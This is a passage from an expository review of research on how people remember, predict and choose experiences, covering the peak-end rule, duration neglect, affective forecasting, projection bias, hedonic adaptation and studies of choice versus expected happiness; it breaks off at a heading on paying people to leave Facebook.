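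The effect on return visits is less certain still. Over a typical follow-up of about five years, 53 percent of patients returned after the extended procedure and 48 percent after the standard one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one, and whether it found anything abnormal. The extended procedure then raised the odds of returning by 41 percent, but the plausible range ran from 2 to 96 percent. The adjustment was justified because the standard group happened to contain more patients of the kinds who usually return. Almost all of the gain came from patients who were otherwise unlikely to come back, of whom 43 percent returned after the extended procedure and 32 percent after the standard one. Among the others, the figures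 were 72 and 71 percent. The result is promising for a measure that costs almost nothing, but it needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

### How well does the rule hold up?

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from studies of the peak-end rule. The correlation between peak-end scores and people's later evaluations was 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which means that the scores account for about a third of the variation in the evaluations. The effect of duration was close to zero. The beginning of an episode, its least intense moment and its overall trend predicted evaluations less well than the peak and end did.

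But Alaybek and colleagues also found that the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain and 0.33 with the final pain. *Back to Bentham?* presents the peak and end as a summary that people use in place of the whole episode. However, *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of people doing a demanding mental task, found that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict remembered discomfort, while the total did not.

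These accounts are hard to tell apart because a plain average leaves out duration too. If the cold-water students' pain stayed near 8.5 for the whole first minute, adding the milder half-minute lowered their average to about 7.8, so someone who remembered the average would also have preferred the long trial. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula (P + E) / 2. Duration neglect is also more damaging to the idea that choices maximize experienced utility.

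The early experiments also covered a narrow range of life. As *Back to Bentham?* acknowledges, the episodes were short, the people were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) examined everyday life, using 131,575 reports from 1,889 people. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how people later judged their well-being over the period. The size of the influence depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether the researchers counted a peak as a moment, a day or a week. A better question may therefore reduce the bias, which matters to anyone who relies on a single overall rating, such as one of a holiday or a conversation with an AI system.

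For single days the rule may hardly apply. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research with the Day Reconstruction Method in three national samples. The best predictor of how people judged a day was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Waking days are about equally long, so ranking them by this average is nearly the same as ranking them by total utility. This suggests that people can judge ordinary days roughly as the theory of total utility recommends. But reconstructing the day in a diary may have helped them, because it reminds people of long dull stretches they would otherwise leave out.

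Some attempts to extend the peak-end rule have failed. An earlier study had found that people were less satisfied with a very desirable gift followed by a lesser one than with the very desirable gift alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults (2019)* describes three attempts to reproduce this result, with 988 people aged 2 to 97, which found little sign of the effect. Two small gifts are easy to count, so this may be another case in which people notice that more is better.

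The rule also weakens with time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarizes research finding that peaks and ends stop predicting evaluations well somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, when people begin to rely on general knowledge of what such events are like. Fredrickson and Kahneman saw a hint of this within an hour. They asked another 96 people to rank the films. Those who did not know in advance that they would be ranking them put the puppy higher and the waves breaking on a beach lower than those who did, perhaps because the idea of a puppy is more appealing than watching one for a minute and a half.

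When people are trying to achieve something, the outcome can matter more than the peak. Carmon and Kahneman had people wait in simulated queues. Those who joined an unusually short queue stayed hopeful for some time, even if it moved slowly. When they gave up hope of a short wait, their mood turned sharply negative, and their overall evaluations reflected only this disappointment. Fredrickson had pairs of strangers talk for several hours. How they felt in the last conversation strongly predicted their view of the whole relationship if they believed it was over, but not if they expected to meet again. An ending seems to count both because it is recent and because of what people take it to mean.

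These findings may not apply to episodes lasting years. Fredrickson and Kahneman ask whether prisoners who gradually adapt to prison might remember a long sentence as less bad than a short one, but they cannot answer that from experiments with two-minute films.

### The experiencing self and the remembering self

Kahneman later described the conflict between experience and memory as a conflict between two selves. The experiencing self lives through each moment, has instant utilities, and can answer the question "Does it hurt now?" The remembering self has remembered utility and answers the question "How was it?" when the episode is over. The selves are a metaphor for two points of view that one person can take. In this metaphor, the remembering self decides whether to repeat something, so the experience affects the choice only through what the person remembers of it. The amnesiac with the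 faulty toaster is an extreme case, because he remembers nothing of the experience.

People easily overlook the difference between an experience and their memory of it because the memory is all they have left. Scientific American quotes Kahneman as calling the confusion of experience with memory "a compelling cognitive illusion". A friend who says that a scratch in the recording ruined a concert may have enjoyed forty minutes of music before the scratch. The scratch spoiled the memory of those minutes but didn't change how much the friend enjoyed them at the time.

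There may be an evolutionary reason for duration neglect. Rats that have received repeated electric shocks show more fear if the shocks were stronger, but not if they lasted longer. Kahneman and colleagues suggest in *Back to Bentham?* that memories of good and bad situations tell an animal what to approach and what to avoid, and that natural selection favours whatever increases fitness, even if it doesn't minimize pain. An animal that remembers how dangerous a place is may not need to remember how long it suffered there.

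### Is it a mistake to choose by memory?

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone who chose it would have refused a dry towel after 60 seconds and kept a hand in the slowly warming water. They also conclude that the students were not knowingly accepting extra pain in exchange for a better memory of the trial. The students' answers support this, because most of them believed that the long trial had hurt less.

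But a person could knowingly accept more pain for a better memory, and this would not always be foolish. People enjoy some memories and suffer from others, sometimes for much longer than the original episode lasted. Total utility can include these later feelings, as it does with the safari slide shows. In the cold-water case, the long trial added about 194 point-seconds of pain. If its better ending later made the student's recollections one point less unpleasant, just over three minutes of recollection would offset the extra pain. Few people will spend that long brooding on a tub of cold water, but many will spend far longer remembering a wedding or the birth of a child, and for such events they could reasonably choose based on the quality of the memory.

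This argument supports giving memories weight, but not choosing by remembered utility alone. The pleasure of remembering has to be added to the utility of the original episode, not substituted for it. Someone who ignores a holiday's 50 hours of misery because of one glorious sunset has to think about the sunset very often for the pleasure to outweigh the misery.

Memory also gives episodes a meaning that no single moment has. A climber who reaches the summit after two miserable days may call the climb one of the best things she has ever done. If she means that it was worth doing, the length of her misery does not make her wrong, because she is judging an achievement rather than adding up feelings. She would be mistaken only if she concluded that the climb had felt good and booked another expecting to enjoy it. The cold-water trials are good evidence that memory can mislead people about how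 an episode felt. But they involved no such achievement, so they do not show how much weight an episode's meaning should have relative to how it felt.

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. Kahneman and colleagues point out that asking the patient may not settle this. Few people would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet most people who had been through both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. On the question of pain, the advance refusal deserves more weight, because experience, which usually makes a choice better informed, here leaves people with a false belief about which version hurt more. The case for the longer procedure is stronger if it brings patients back for an examination that could save their lives. A doctor could explain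 this and let them decide. However, Redelmeier and colleagues kept their patients unaware of the extra minutes, so nobody knows whether the gentler ending would still improve the memory of patients who knew its purpose.

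## How well do people predict what they will enjoy?

Someone who remembered every past experience perfectly would still have to predict how a new job or a new city would feel. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasting. People are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad. Most know, for example, that a weekend in Paris would be more enjoyable than gallbladder surgery (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998, *Immune Neglect*). They are worse at predicting how strongly an event will affect them, and for how long. The tendency to overestimate both is called the impact bias. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out that a buyer who overestimates the pleasure of a new car might do better to spend the money on something else.

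### Overlooking one's own ability to cope

Assistant professors at American universities work for years towards tenure, which is a permanent post, and usually lose their job if they are denied it. Gilbert and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be at various times up to ten years after getting or being denied tenure. Another 67 people who had received their tenure decision there in the previous ten years reported how happy they actually were.

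| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failed to get tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Failed to get tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The actual difference was about 0.5, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. They were roughly right about years six to ten, so they knew they would recover but were wrong about how soon.

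This famous result rests on very few people, since only seven of those denied tenure were within five years of the decision. The predictions also came from a different group than the people who had lived through the decision. Those who would have minded failure most may have worked hardest to avoid it, so the people who were denied tenure may have been those who cared less.

To rule this out, Gilbert and colleagues followed the same people through an election. In 1994 they questioned voters leaving a polling station in Texas, and a month later reached 25 of them by telephone. The 15 who had supported the losing candidate for governor had rated their general happiness at 5.00 before the result and predicted that it would drop to 4.07 if George Bush won. He won, and a month later they rated it at 5.33. Their average rating of how good a governor Bush would be also rose, from 2.93 to 3.60, though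 they had expected it to stay the same and he had not yet taken office.

Gilbert and colleagues think that the mind has a kind of immune system against unhappiness. People who lose something find reasons why they never wanted it, or find merits in what they are stuck with. This works best when people don't notice they are doing it, so they don't account for it when they predict how they will feel. Gilbert and colleagues call this omission immune neglect.

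They tested the idea by giving people bad news that was either easy or hard to explain away. In one experiment, students learned that they belonged to the worst of three personality types, some from a computer program and others from a team of highly skilled clinicians, whose opinion is harder to dismiss. Someone who understood how people cope would expect to get over the computer's verdict sooner. Across three experiments of this kind, people predicted that their unhappiness would last equally long whether or not the situation made coping easy.

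If immune neglect were the only cause, people would overestimate their reactions only to bad events, since nobody tries to feel less happy about good ones. The first three studies in *Immune Neglect* mostly fit this pattern. Gilbert and colleagues pooled them and found an effect size, expressed as a correlation, of about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones. But the professors who had recently got tenure were also less happy than their colleagues had predicted, which immune neglect cannot explain.

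### Giving one difference too much weight

The focusing illusion causes errors in predictions about good and bad events alike. People who judge a whole while attending to one part of it give that part too much weight. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, tested for it among 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

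Students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their own lives, differing by 0.01 points after adjusting for their backgrounds. But Midwesterners predicted that a student like themselves would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians predicted a difference of 0.64.

The students were roughly right about the weather. Californians were 4.03 points more satisfied with their winters than Midwesterners were, and Midwesterners had predicted a gap of 4.42. But the students wrongly assumed that satisfaction with the weather would carry over into satisfaction with life. On a five-point scale, they also rated climate as more important to the well-being of someone in the other region (3.28) than to that of someone in their own (3.06). Once Schkade and Kahneman accounted for predicted satisfaction with the climate, the predicted difference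 in overall satisfaction was no longer statistically significant.

The error was modest, about a third of the standard deviation of the predictions, and none of the students predicted their own feelings about moving. Satisfaction with life is also an overall judgment, not a total of instant utilities, and Schkade and Kahneman accept that the two regions differ in how pleasant they are to live in. A Californian who enjoys the sun on her way to class every morning may not think of it when someone asks about her life as a whole. So the students misjudged how Californians would rate their lives, but they may have been right that daily life feels better in California.

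The same illusion could explain why outsiders overestimate how miserable disability makes people. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known a paraplegic person estimated that bad moods outnumbered good ones, by 43 percent to 32 percent. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 53 percent good moods and 20 percent bad. They had presumably seen that person enjoy a meal or some gossip, and such pleasures are hard to keep in mind when all one knows about someone is that they use a wheelchair.

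### Projecting present tastes onto the future

People also make prediction errors about things as familiar as hunger. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones included crisps and chocolate bars. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and they knew at which of these times the snack would arrive. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

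| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

(Read and van Leeuwen's own table implies 44 percent rather than 42.) People took their future hunger into account, since those who expected to be hungry chose more unhealthy snacks. But their hunger when they chose also affected their choice, although it would have passed by the time the snack arrived.

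Loewenstein and colleagues call this projection bias. People know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, mood or addiction. Someone now in state s′ who will be in state s later predicts the utility

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′).

α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 the person expects future tastes to be the same as present ones. Suppose a snack is worth 10 to a shopper when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and that α = 0.5. If she shops while hungry for an evening when she will be full, she predicts the snack will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. At a price of 4 she buys it and loses 2. If she shops while full for an evening when she will be hungry, she also predicts 6, and at a price of 8 she turns down a snack that would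 have been worth 10.

The snack choices give a rough idea of how large α is. If we assume that people chose according to their true tastes when they would be equally hungry at the time of choosing and the time of eating, the change from hungry to full should have reduced unhealthy choices by 52 percentage points, from 78 percent to 26. When hungry people chose for a time when they would be full, unhealthy choices fell by only 36 points, so they missed 31 percent of the change. Full people choosing for a hungry afternoon missed 42 percent. The calculation is only indicative, because it uses percentages of people rather than amounts of utility.

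Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment with coffee mugs that gave similar figures. People who owned a mug wanted 6.37 dollars for it on average, and people without one would pay only 1.85. The experimenters rewarded both groups for guessing the other's price correctly. The buyers guessed that owners would ask 4.39 dollars, and the owners guessed that buyers would offer 3.93. The true prices were 4.52 dollars apart, and each group underestimated that difference by about 45 percent. In this experiment, though, people were predicting the feelings of others.

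Loewenstein and colleagues show that errors from projection bias need not cancel out over time, even though a shopper whose tastes vary will be too keen on some days and too reluctant on others. Suppose an exercise machine is worth 10 a day to a shopper when she feels energetic and 2 when she doesn't, and both moods are equally common, so its average worth is 6. If α = 0.5, she predicts an average of 8 on an energetic day and 4 on a lazy one. At a cost of 7 a day she shouldn't buy it, and on a lazy day she won't, but she will if she visits the shop on an energetic day. Because buying is usually easier than undoing a purchase, people who can keep reconsidering will on average buy too many durable goods. The same bias could lead a stressed student to take up smoking with a plan to quit after graduation, because she underestimates how much she will want cigarettes by then.

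Read and van Leeuwen also found a change that α does not explain. When they came back with the snacks and let people choose again, most of those who had ordered fruit switched to something unhealthy. These included people who were as hungry as they had been when they ordered a week earlier, and so had not needed to imagine a different level of hunger. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to the pull of immediate pleasure. On this account, people failed to carry out their plan rather than failing to predict what they would enjoy.

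### Illness, widowhood and unemployment

Some changes in circumstances last for years, but people's feelings about them fade. In *Hedonic Adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) use the title phrase to mean a reduction in the emotional intensity of good or bad circumstances. Someone who fails to foresee this adaptation will assume that the first weeks of a new situation are typical of all the weeks that follow.

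*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) is the study that bears most directly on experienced utility. It measured the mood of 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a blood-filtering machine three times a week, and of 49 healthy people, each matched to a patient of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, as they went about their ordinary lives, all of them carried a handheld computer that prompted them every 90 minutes or two hours to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

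The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined living on dialysis, they predicted an average mood of −0.38, which is unpleasant on balance, whereas the patients' actual mood was pleasant on balance. The patients also overestimated how much illness lowers mood, not realizing how much they had adapted. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the healthy group's actual average.

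The patients who took part may have been unusually cheerful, since only 35 percent of those eligible agreed to do so. But most of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was 0.74. Patients may also have lowered their standards for what counts as pleasant. Riis and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt it, because earlier work found an even larger gap between patients and outsiders when the points on the scale were precisely defined. People on dialysis may also lose things other than good moods, and whether patients' or the public's ratings should guide health spending is a separate question.

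Loewenstein and colleagues report a similar result from a study that followed the same patients over time. People waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later. Those who got a kidney had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't had a higher one. The error seems to come more from neglecting adaptation than from the focusing illusion. Healthy people's estimates of patients' quality of life could move closer to the patients' own after researchers got the healthy people to think carefully about adaptation. When researchers instead tried to widen people's focus to the rest of a patient's life, the estimates got worse.

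*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2019) studied a much larger and more ordinary population. The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same people every year. From 1991 to 2004, it asked them how satisfied they were with life, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the prediction people made at their first interview after a major event with their satisfaction five years later. The table gives estimates from the 2017 version of the paper. Each figure is a change from the person's own satisfaction level more than three years before the event, adjusted for age and other circumstances.

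| Event | Change in the first year | Change predicted for five years later | Actual change five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Widowed people recovered by about 1.26 points and foresaw only about half of it. Odermatt and Stutzer calculate the unforeseen share as

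α = (predicted change − actual later change) / (first-year change − actual later change),

which for widowhood is (−0.617 − 0.017) / (−1.241 − 0.017) = 0.50. It was 0.33 for unemployment, 0.56 for disability and 0.48 for marriage. The evidence is firm for widowhood and unemployment. It is weaker for disability and marriage, where the errors were significant only at the 10 percent level, and the error for marriage shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer kept only people whose prediction and outcome they could both observe.

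This α is broader than the one in the projection-bias formula, because it also covers mistaken beliefs about what will happen. A widow may underestimate her chance of finding a new partner as well as her ability to get used to living alone. But people who were still widowed or disabled five years later had made errors of similar size, so at least part of the error was a failure to foresee adaptation. Odermatt and Stutzer also looked separately at people whose workplace had closed, to check whether the error for unemployment arose simply because gloomy people were more likely to lose their jobs. The error in this group was more than twice as large as for unemployment in general.

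How far people adapt depends on the event. On average, widowed people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction after about three years, while people who had lost a job or become disabled were still below theirs after five. The figure for unemployment understates how hard it is to get used to being out of work, because it includes everyone who had found a new job by then. Odermatt and Stutzer note that earlier research also found no full recovery among people who stayed unemployed. So a newly unemployed man who expects to be less satisfied for years is right, but he misjudges how much less. According to a University of Basel summary carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, people adapt easily to material goods and less easily to social circumstances, although the full recovery of the widowed does not fit this well.

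Noise may be an exception to this pattern. Loewenstein and colleagues mention studies in which people expected to get used to noise but, if anything, grew more irritated by it. Someone who takes a cheap flat beside a motorway may be making the opposite mistake from the assistant professors, by overestimating how much they will adapt.

### Does the question create the error?

In most of these studies, researchers named an event and then asked people to predict how happy they would be. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that this procedure may produce much of the impact bias. If researchers ask a student how happy she would be in general two months after a breakup, she may reasonably think they mean how she would feel about the breakup, and answer that she would be miserable. Another student, whose relationship ended two months ago, is asked only how happy she is these days, and thinks of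 her courses and friends. Both may answer truthfully, but the researchers record the difference between their answers as a prediction error. Wilson and Gilbert defended the impact bias in a 2013 reply.

Asking people about one part of their lives can influence how they then rate their happiness. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study in which students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers correlated at 0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first.

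Gilbert and colleagues had considered a similar objection in 1998. They replied that they had asked people how happy they would be in general, and that someone who forgets she will be thinking about other things by then is making a real mistake. The dispute depends largely on how people interpret such questions. The reply is a good one if the forecasters understood the question as intended, but it fails if they thought they were predicting their feelings about the event, because then they had not forgotten anything.

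Some of the evidence avoids this problem. In the laboratory experiments in *Immune Neglect*, people reported their feelings only minutes after the bad news, when it must still have been on their minds, yet they had overestimated how bad they would feel. The Amsterdam office workers chose snacks and answered no questions about happiness. The German survey asked about satisfaction in five years without mentioning widowhood or unemployment, and Odermatt and Stutzer still found errors. But people answered the question about the future straight after the one about the present, and may have stayed close to their first number. A recently widowed woman may also feel uncomfortable telling an interviewer that she expects to be happier soon.

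The errors were much smaller in the German survey, at 6 percent of the scale for widowhood and 2 percent for unemployment. By comparison, healthy people misjudged life on dialysis by 27 percent of the mood scale, and the assistant professors misjudged the first years after failure by 21 percent of their scale. The studies covered different events, and the Germans made their predictions after the event had happened, which should have made the task easier. Still, the comparison fits the idea that naming the event increases the error but does not cause all of it.

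Even an error that depends on the question asked could affect real decisions. A professor deciding whether to give up her weekends for the next two years asks herself how she would feel if she were denied tenure, which focuses her attention on tenure just as a questionnaire would. If she answers "terrible" and means only that she would feel terrible about the denial, her prediction is correct. She makes a mistake if she then treats that answer as a forecast of how happy she would be in general.

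### When people predict well

Some forecasts in these studies were accurate. Students without a partner predicted that their happiness six months into a relationship would be 5.79 out of 7, and students in relationships reported between 5.7 and 5.9. But students who had never been through a breakup predicted that their happiness two months after one would be 3.89, while those who had recently had one reported 5.42. Germans who had just separated correctly predicted that their satisfaction would return to its usual level within five years. Many of them had presumably chosen to separate because they expected life to improve, which may have made recovery easier for them to imagine than it is for widows.

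Experience does not always prevent these mistakes. Office workers have been hungry thousands of times, and the dialysis patients had been ill for years, yet both groups still predicted poorly. But people do sometimes learn from comparing their expectations with what happened. Odermatt and Stutzer cite research on East Germans, who were far too optimistic about their future satisfaction after the Berlin Wall fell but became much more realistic within about five years.

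The best-established of these errors is that people overestimate how long a bad event will make them unhappy, though the size of the error is much less certain. The German estimates, which are least open to the objection about wording, suggest that people fail to predict between about a third and a little over half of their later adjustment. The influence of a passing state such as hunger is also well supported, at least for choices. The evidence that people overestimate the lasting effects of good events is weaker.

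An exaggerated forecast does not always lead to a bad choice. The assistant professors were probably right to want tenure, even though they expected it to matter about five times as much as it did in the first few years. The exaggeration does harm when they decide what to give up for tenure, because someone who expects a gain of 2.5 points will make sacrifices that a gain of 0.5 would not justify. For the same reason, willingness to pay is a poorer guide to experienced utility than a simple ranking of the options. Even a ranking could be wrong in the dialysis study, since a patient who wrongly expects to be unhappy most of the time may choose a dangerous operation to avoid a life she would have found pleasant.

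## Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

People who remember and predict their feelings well may still choose something they enjoy less, because they want things besides enjoyment. Suppose a newly qualified doctor takes a job at a famous hospital instead of a relaxed one near her friends, and is less happy there than she would have been at the other. She may have wrongly expected to enjoy the famous hospital more, or she may have expected to enjoy it less and gone there for the training.

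These explanations have opposite implications for her welfare. If she misjudged how the job would feel, a warning from a friend would have helped her. But if she chose the job for the training, an official who steered her to the relaxed hospital would have made her worse off by her own standards, and a measure of welfare based only on her feelings would not count that loss.

To tell these cases apart, an observer has to know what she expected when she chose. If she expected to be less happy at the famous hospital but still chose it, a bad forecast can't explain her choice. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) therefore asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier.

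### Asking both questions

The 2,699 respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, the choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed six. Across all the scenarios, people chose the option they predicted would give them more happiness or life satisfaction 83 percent of the time.

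The mismatches followed a pattern. The table gives the percentages of Cornell students whose two answers conflicted, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option / second option | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an interest / practical career | 35% | 3% |
| More sleep / more income | 23% | 1% |
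| Sociable college / selective college | 22% | 3% |
| More time / more money | 14% | 5% |
| Visit family / save the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| Apple / orange | 3% | 2% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit scenario as a check because the choice affects little besides enjoyment. Careless answers should produce conflicts between choice and expected happiness about equally often in each direction, as happened with the fruit. But in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier.

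The figure of 83 percent depends on which trade-offs the researchers offered. Some of the Denver patients chose between a high income and a career that would leave a legacy, at three levels of income. About 12 percent gave conflicting answers at each level, but 22 percent did at one or more levels. Someone who would give up a little happiness for a legacy might not give up a lot, so a single question can miss the conflict.

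Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, social life and physical comfort. They then estimated how strongly each aspect was associated with choice when the others stayed the same. Several aspects still mattered after accounting for expected happiness, which would not be expected if people cared only about their own happiness. A one-point advantage in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 0.46-point shift in choice on a six-point scale. The corresponding figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 for control over one's life, 0.08 for the family's happiness and 0.06 for social status.

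Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choices. It accounted for 38 percent of the variation, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 percent. The other aspects mattered more for the choice between an interest and a practical career, where adding them raised the share from 24 to 37 percent. Expected happiness therefore seems to predict lunch choices better than career choices.

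Only 7 percent of the students said that any conflict between their answers was a mistake, though 23 percent thought they might regret one. Weakness of will explains at most some of the conflicts. In 28 percent of cases, what people said they would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose. But purpose and the other goals still mattered when Benjamin and colleagues analyzed the choices people would want to make.

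A different kind of mistake is harder to rule out. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that people give too much weight to things that seem rational to care about, such as salary, and too little to how they expect to feel. On this view, a student who picks the $140,000 job has predicted her feelings correctly but is wrong to choose against them. We can't tell from her answers whether she made this mistake or had a considered wish for money. She could settle the matter by explaining what the money was for, and many students did explain their conflicting answers by mentioning their families or long-term careers.

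The choices were also hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the conflict. The percentages favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 10.8 points when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each.

### Doctors ranking hospitals

Graduating medical students in the United States make a real choice of this kind when they rank the hospital training programmes, called residencies, where they have interviewed. They deliberate for months, and the national system that uses these rankings to match them to programmes gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences. Benjamin and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 of these students, typically 11 days after they submitted their rankings and before they knew the result.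 The students rated each of their top four programmes from 1 to 100 for how happy they expected to be there on a typical day, and for features such as prestige and location.

When students expected to be happier at one programme than at another, they had ranked that programme higher 71 percent of the time. The figure was 77 percent for expected satisfaction with life, and 80 percent for where they expected their life to fall on a scale from the worst possible to the best possible. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. These figures may be too high, because students who had just ranked the programmes may have adjusted their other answers to fit.

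The students also gave features different weights when they chose and when they predicted their happiness. If two programmes differ by d on one feature, as a fraction of the 100-point scale, and are alike in every other measured respect, the probability of ranking the better one higher is

e^(b·d) / (1 + e^(b·d)),

where b is the weight of that feature. Prestige had a weight of 2.5 in choice and 0 in expected happiness. With a 20-point difference, d is 0.2, so the more prestigious programme has a 62 percent chance of coming out ahead in choice but only an even chance in expected happiness. The same calculation for other features gives the following figures.

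| A 20-point advantage in | Chance of ranking it higher | Chance of expecting to be happier there |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 63% | 52% |
| Future career prospects | 65% | 54% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% |

To test whether the students expected prestige to make them happier after training, Benjamin and colleagues asked how happy they would be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and after they retired. They combined these answers with expected happiness during the residency, choosing the weights that best predicted the students' rankings. A programme with a 20-point advantage in prestige still had only about a 51 percent chance of higher expected happiness over the whole of life. This is good evidence that the students wanted prestige for more than the happiness they expected from it. However, the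 answers could have missed small gains that last for decades, because in more than half of the comparisons a student gave both programmes the same rating for a later period.

The weight students give to a partner's wishes also makes it harder to say what their own preferences are. Some students said their submitted ranking was not their true order of preference, and most of their explanations involved family or location. A student who moves to her husband's city may be doing what she most wants or giving way to him, and her ranking would be the same in both cases.

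### Changing course on a coin toss

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) followed people to see how their choices turned out, which neither of these studies did. People struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, visited a website and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses and sent surveys two and six months later.

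People who quit their jobs differ in many ways from people who stay, so a simple comparison of their happiness would not reveal what quitting did. The coin avoids this problem, because chance alone decided who got heads. If the toss affected happiness only by causing some people to make a change, the effect of changing is

(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

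For decisions that independent raters considered important, heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed course after six months. Levitt estimated that the change raised their happiness by 2.15 points, with a plausible range of about 0.9 to 3.4. His article describes the happiness scale as having seven points in some places and ten in others, but it must be ten because some average ratings are above 7. At two months, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, Levitt found no clear effect on happiness at either time.

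Levitt takes the result as a sign that people are too cautious about major changes. If they were truly undecided, he reasons, they should have been equally well off either way. But a person can be undecided overall without being undecided about happiness. A man may be sure that he would be happier if he quit his job, but hesitate because his parents depend on his salary. If he quits because of the coin toss, he becomes happier but his parents lose his support, so the gain in happiness does not show that his hesitation was a mistake.

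Other answers give Levitt's interpretation more support. Two months after the toss, people who had made an important change because of the coin were more likely to think they had decided correctly and to say they would make the same choice again. Someone who had given up a goal he valued more than happiness would probably have answered differently. But people are good at coming to accept their past choices, and someone who has left a job or a partner may need to do so more than someone who stayed.

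The participants were also unusual. Many followed Levitt's Freakonomics podcast or blog, and all were willing to consult a coin toss about a decision in their lives. They returned only 8,159 of the six-month surveys, partly because the project ended before some were due. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply, and Levitt calculates that this could account for 25 to 30 percent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months.

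Another difficulty is that the coin influenced only 11% of people. The estimate divides the difference in happiness between the two groups by 0.11, which makes it about nine times larger. If getting heads made people 0.1 points happier for some other reason, such as the excitement of being told to be brave, it would add about 0.9 points to the estimate. Levitt's checks found no strong bias of this kind from lying or selective replies, but he had too few reports from participants' friends to confirm the effect on happiness independently.

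### Paying people to leave Facebook

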